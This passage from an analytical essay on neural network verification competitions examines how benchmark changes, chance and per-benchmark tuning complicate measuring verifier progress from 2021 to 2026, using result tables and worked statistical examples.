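| Collins RUL CNN | – | 2022: 61 of 62; 2023 and 2024: 62 of 62 | 2022: 61; then 62 | New properties; 46 SAT instances in 2022, 27 in 2023, 32 in 2024 |
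| VGGNet16 | 1,200 | 2022 and 2023: 15 of 18; 2024: 18 of 18 | 2022: 16; 2024: 18 | New images and pixels; properties on whole images added after 2022 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet together | 200 to 300 | 2022: 69 of 98 | At least 72 | Absent in 2023, then split in two |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2024: 149 of 200; 2025: 129; 2026: 160 | – | Two of the four networks dropped, timeout cut, some SAT instances kept on purpose |
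| TinyImageNet | 100 | 2024: 174 of 200; 2025: 175; 2026: 177 | – | Timeout cut, some SAT instances kept on purpose |
| ViT | 100 | 2023: 79 of 200; 2024: 84; 2025: 125; 2026: 123 | – | New images |

The table leaves out UNSAT answers that earned points but are probably or possibly false. These are CGDTest's, which it gives without a proof; NNV's on OVAL21 in 2021 and on CIFAR-100 in 2025; and Marabou's and ACT's on all 200 ViT instances.

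It also leaves out Marabou's results on OVAL21 in 2022. According to the running times that Müller and colleagues list, Marabou gave no answer on the first ten instances and UNSAT on the other twenty. It took about 6 seconds on each of the first ten of those twenty and about 4.3 seconds on each of the last ten, regardless of how long other tools took. One of the twenty had a counterexample, so Marabou lost 100 points for it, but it received credit for the other 19. Its false ViT proofs a year later followed the same pattern.

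Some of the SAT answers from 2021 are also unchecked, because the competition did not require counterexamples until 2022. That requirement left one of the 62 Collins RUL CNN instances unsolved that year. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for that instance but did not save it, and nnenum solved the other 61.

### Series with nothing left to solve

ACAS Xu is the only series in the table whose instances have certainly stayed the same. Its networks and properties are older than the competition, and its timeout has not changed since 2021. It therefore allows the cleanest comparison between years, but the leading tools had little left to solve after 2021, when six of them solved at least 183 of the 186 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 185 in both 2021 and 2022, with one more proof and one fewer counterexample in 2022.

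The series can still show improvement in weaker tools. In 2021 NNV solved 29 of the 186 instances, all of them UNSAT. In 2026 it solved 52 of the first 54 instances alone, at least 23 more in total with the same timeout. Its machine had also changed, so the software may not account for the whole gain.

NN4Sys, TLL Verify Bench and Collins RUL CNN reached their maximum in their first or second year. After that, their results can show that a tool has become worse, but the best tool can improve only in speed. NN4Sys gained its cardinality estimators in 2022, and its count rose from 75 to 152 to 194 because the proposers added instances.

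### The benchmark kept for measuring progress

The organisers carried CIFAR2020 over from the first competition to measure the progress of the whole field. It was well suited to this because its instances are not chosen at random. For each of three networks, the benchmark uses the first 100 images of the CIFAR-10 test set, excluding those the network misclassifies. Bak et al. and Müller et al. describe this procedure in the same words, with the same radii and the same five-minute timeout.

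The results don't fit an unchanged benchmark.

| Tool | 2021 (UNSAT + SAT) | 2022 (UNSAT + SAT) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 190 (148 + 42) | 129 (95 + 34) |
| VeriNet | 181 (139 + 42) | 126 (91 + 35) |
| nnenum | 75 (62 + 13) | 85 (66 + 19) |

Two tools that improved on other benchmarks each lost about 30% of their answers on this one. It is much more likely that the 2022 benchmark had fewer instances than that both tools got worse. The absence of one of the three networks could explain a loss of that size, though the 2022 description still includes all three. If the organisers removed instances and added none, nnenum solved at least ten that it had missed in 2021. The counts show neither a gain nor a loss for the two leading tools.

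Brix and colleagues report that few instances in this benchmark remained unsolved after 2022, which made it "a very insensitive measure for further improvements". The 2023 and 2024 competitions did not include it.

### New images on the same networks

The MNIST FC and OVAL21 benchmarks used the same networks, timeouts and number of instances in 2021 and 2022. The only differences were the images and, in OVAL21, the radii, which depend on the images.

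A tool's count can rise by luck if the new images happen to be easier. Suppose a tool can solve a share p of all the instances that a proposer might draw, and each year's benchmark is an independent random sample of n. The difference between two years then has a standard error of

√(2p(1 − p)/n).

Chance alone rarely produces a difference of more than twice the standard error. For n = 30 and p = 2/3, that is 24 percentage points, or about seven instances.

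On OVAL21, α,β-CROWN solved twelve more instances, well beyond that limit. VeriNet solved five more (from 13 to 18) and nnenum one more (from 3 to 4), both within the limit. If the new images had been much easier, VeriNet and nnenum should have gained more, although nnenum solved so few instances that its small gain is weak evidence.

The way the OVAL team chose the radii also makes the two years more comparable. For each image, one search looked for the largest radius at which a standard attack still failed, and another for the smallest radius at which a fixed bounding method could no longer prove robustness. With L for the smaller of the two results and U for the larger, the radius was

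ε = L/3 + 2U/3.

For example, if the bounds fail from 0.006 upwards and the attack succeeds only above 0.018, then ε = 0.002 + 0.012 = 0.014. At that radius neither method settles the instance. An image that is easy to verify therefore gets a larger radius, which offsets much of the variation in difficulty between randomly drawn images. Both years used the same attack and the same bounds. The rise from 14 to 26 is the best evidence of real progress between 2021 and 2022, though part of it may come from the wider choice of machines.

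MNIST FC has three times as many instances, but it is less conclusive.

| Tool | 2021 (of 90) | 2022 (of 90) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 70 | 84 | 14 |
| nnenum | 47 | 59 | 12 |
| VeriNet | 60 | 71 | 11 |
| Debona | 59 | 66 | 7 |
| Marabou | 54 | 60 | 6 |

Debona, from RWTH Aachen University, is an offshoot of VeriNet. The 90 instances come from only 15 images, each tested on three networks at two radii. An image that is easy on one network is probably easy on the others. If the 90 instances were independent, a gain of more than about ten would be unlikely to come from chance. If all six instances from an image always had the same outcome, there would in effect be only 15 instances, and that threshold would be more than 20. The true threshold is somewhere in between.

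All five tools gained, which could mean that all five improved or that the 15 new images were easier. VeriNet had also moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU, and nnenum from 48 virtual processors to 64.

### CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT

The 2022 result for the large residual networks, 69 of 98, cannot be compared with the later ones. In 2022, the α,β-CROWN team allowed 200 to 300 seconds per instance, depending on the network, and removed every image on which its attack succeeded. When the networks returned in 2024, the team had dropped the smallest CIFAR-100 network and the one with the most parameters, and the benchmarks included known counterexamples, which are often quick to find. The best tool's share rose from 70% in 2022 to 75% on CIFAR-100 and 87% on TinyImageNet in 2024, but the changes to the benchmarks could account for some or all of the increase.

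Conditions were more stable from 2024 to 2026, and each benchmark had 200 instances. By the formula above, chance should rarely change a count by more than about 18 on CIFAR-100 or 13 on TinyImageNet.

α,β-CROWN's count on CIFAR-100 fell by 20 in 2025 and rose by 31 in 2026. The change was almost entirely in proofs, which went from 117 to 100 to 127, while the number of counterexamples stayed between 29 and 33. The fall is slightly too large to be a likely result of chance, and the recovery is much too large. Slower hardware or a general fault in the tool should also have affected TinyImageNet, where the best count hardly moved. A harder selection of CIFAR-100 images in 2025, or settings that suited those networks badly, would fit both results better. Over the two years together the gain is 11 instances, which is within the range of chance. TinyImageNet gained three.

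The best reliable count on ViT rose clearly, from 84 in 2024 to 125 in 2025, while chance should rarely produce a change of more than 20. The proposers kept the same two small transformers, 100-second timeout and filtering method. The improvement appears to have come in a single step, since the changes from 79 to 84 and from 125 to 123 are small enough to be chance. It is unclear from the counts how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from hardware or tuning. The proofs also remain unchecked because there are no known counterexamples.

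The number of VGGNet16 instances solved rose from 15 in 2023 to 18 in 2024. With only 18 instances in the benchmark, a gain of three could be due to chance. The comparison with 2022 probably understates the progress, because only later editions included properties that let every pixel vary.

### Tuning and old tools

Running tools from different years on the same instances would avoid these problems, but Brix and colleagues argue that it would not measure progress meaningfully, because developers optimise some tools heavily for a single year's benchmarks.

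The rules allow a team to choose different settings for each benchmark. In practice, teams can also do this for each network, because a tool can select settings based on a network's statistics, such as its size. The tool descriptions mention smaller adjustments in addition to MN-BaB's hand-picked modes and α,β-CROWN's use of CPLEX on OVAL21 alone. For the 2021 competition, nnenum's developer optimised some of the tool's LP time limits for ACAS Xu. In 2022, VeraPak, a tool from Utah State University that searches a grid of points, used steps of 1/256 on image classifiers and 1/1000 of each input's range on everything else.

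According to Brix and colleagues, the performance of a verification tool can vary significantly with its settings, which are hard to choose for anyone who does not know the tool well.

The following invented figures show how tuning distorts a rerun. Each benchmark has 100 instances. Tuning lets either tool solve 20 more instances, and with equal tuning the new tool solves five more than the old one.

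| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 80 (tuned) | 60 |
| New tool | 65 | 85 (tuned) |

The new tool appears to be better by 25 instances on the new benchmark and worse by 15 on the old one. Neither figure is close to the true gain of five. They average to five only because tuning helps both tools equally and the two benchmarks are equally hard, which is unlikely with real tools and benchmarks.

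Old tools can also be hard to rerun. VeriNet's developers say that the version they entered in 2022 is not public. The 2021 and 2022 reports give the same version identifier for nnenum's code, but the 2022 report describes new support for max pooling, so the identifier is probably wrong in at least one of the reports. Several tools need licences for commercial software such as Gurobi, CPLEX, Xpress or Matlab, and an old tool may not support the operations in a new network.

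### Proposals for a permanent yardstick

Brix and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that changing benchmarks and tools made it hard to track the field's progress from year to year. They thought that bringing back every old benchmark would burden the teams too much, and suggested instead choosing one challenging and representative benchmark each year and keeping it, with a score, in later editions. Müller and colleagues had already listed scored benchmarks for tracking progress among their ideas for the future. The reports by Kaulen and colleagues (2025) and Ladner and colleagues (2026) still list them as a future idea.

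Such a benchmark would have to balance the risk of tuning against the risk of random variation. If the instances stay the same every year, their selection adds no random variation to the comparison, but developers can tune their tools to them. Using new instances each year prevents tuning to individual ones, but small gains are then hard to distinguish from chance. With 200 instances and a tool that solves about three quarters of them, a real gain of ten instances would usually be too small to detect.

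Brix and colleagues also suggest restricting tuning on some or all benchmarks, for example by generating random networks as well as random properties. Developers would then have to build tools that choose their own settings, and old tools would be at less of a disadvantage on new benchmarks. Another proposal is to accept new versions of tools throughout the year, which would keep the results up to date, but teams could tune their tools on the instances used for the evaluation.

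### A comparison without the developers' tuning

In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König and colleagues (2024) compared verifiers as a practitioner would use them, without adapting them to each benchmark as developers do for the competition. They tested several CPU and GPU tools on local robustness properties of 79 image classifiers. No tool was best on all instances. The tools partly complemented each other, so a portfolio (a set of tools used together) could do better than any single one.

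One of their measures of this was the Shapley value, which divides the credit for a portfolio's results among its tools. A tool's value is the average number of instances it adds across all possible orders of adding the tools to the portfolio. Suppose tool P solves instances 1, 2 and 3, and tool Q solves 3 and 4. If P comes first, it adds three instances and Q adds one. If Q comes first, each adds two. P's value is therefore 2.5 and Q's is 1.5, which add up to the four instances solved.

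The competition results suggest a smaller benefit from using several tools, at least on some benchmarks. On VGGNet16 in 2022, α,β-CROWN solved 15 instances, and all the other tools together solved only one that it missed. Tuning may partly explain this, since a team that adjusts its tool to every benchmark can remove weaknesses that an ordinary user would encounter. But König and colleagues also used different networks and properties, so comparing the two sets of results does not isolate the effect of tuning. Their study also does not measure progress over time, because it compares tools with each other rather than with their earlier versions.

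Brix and colleagues have proposed a competition category for programs that choose among existing verifiers. They say such a program would have to offer enough beyond the individual tools, many of which already combine several methods.
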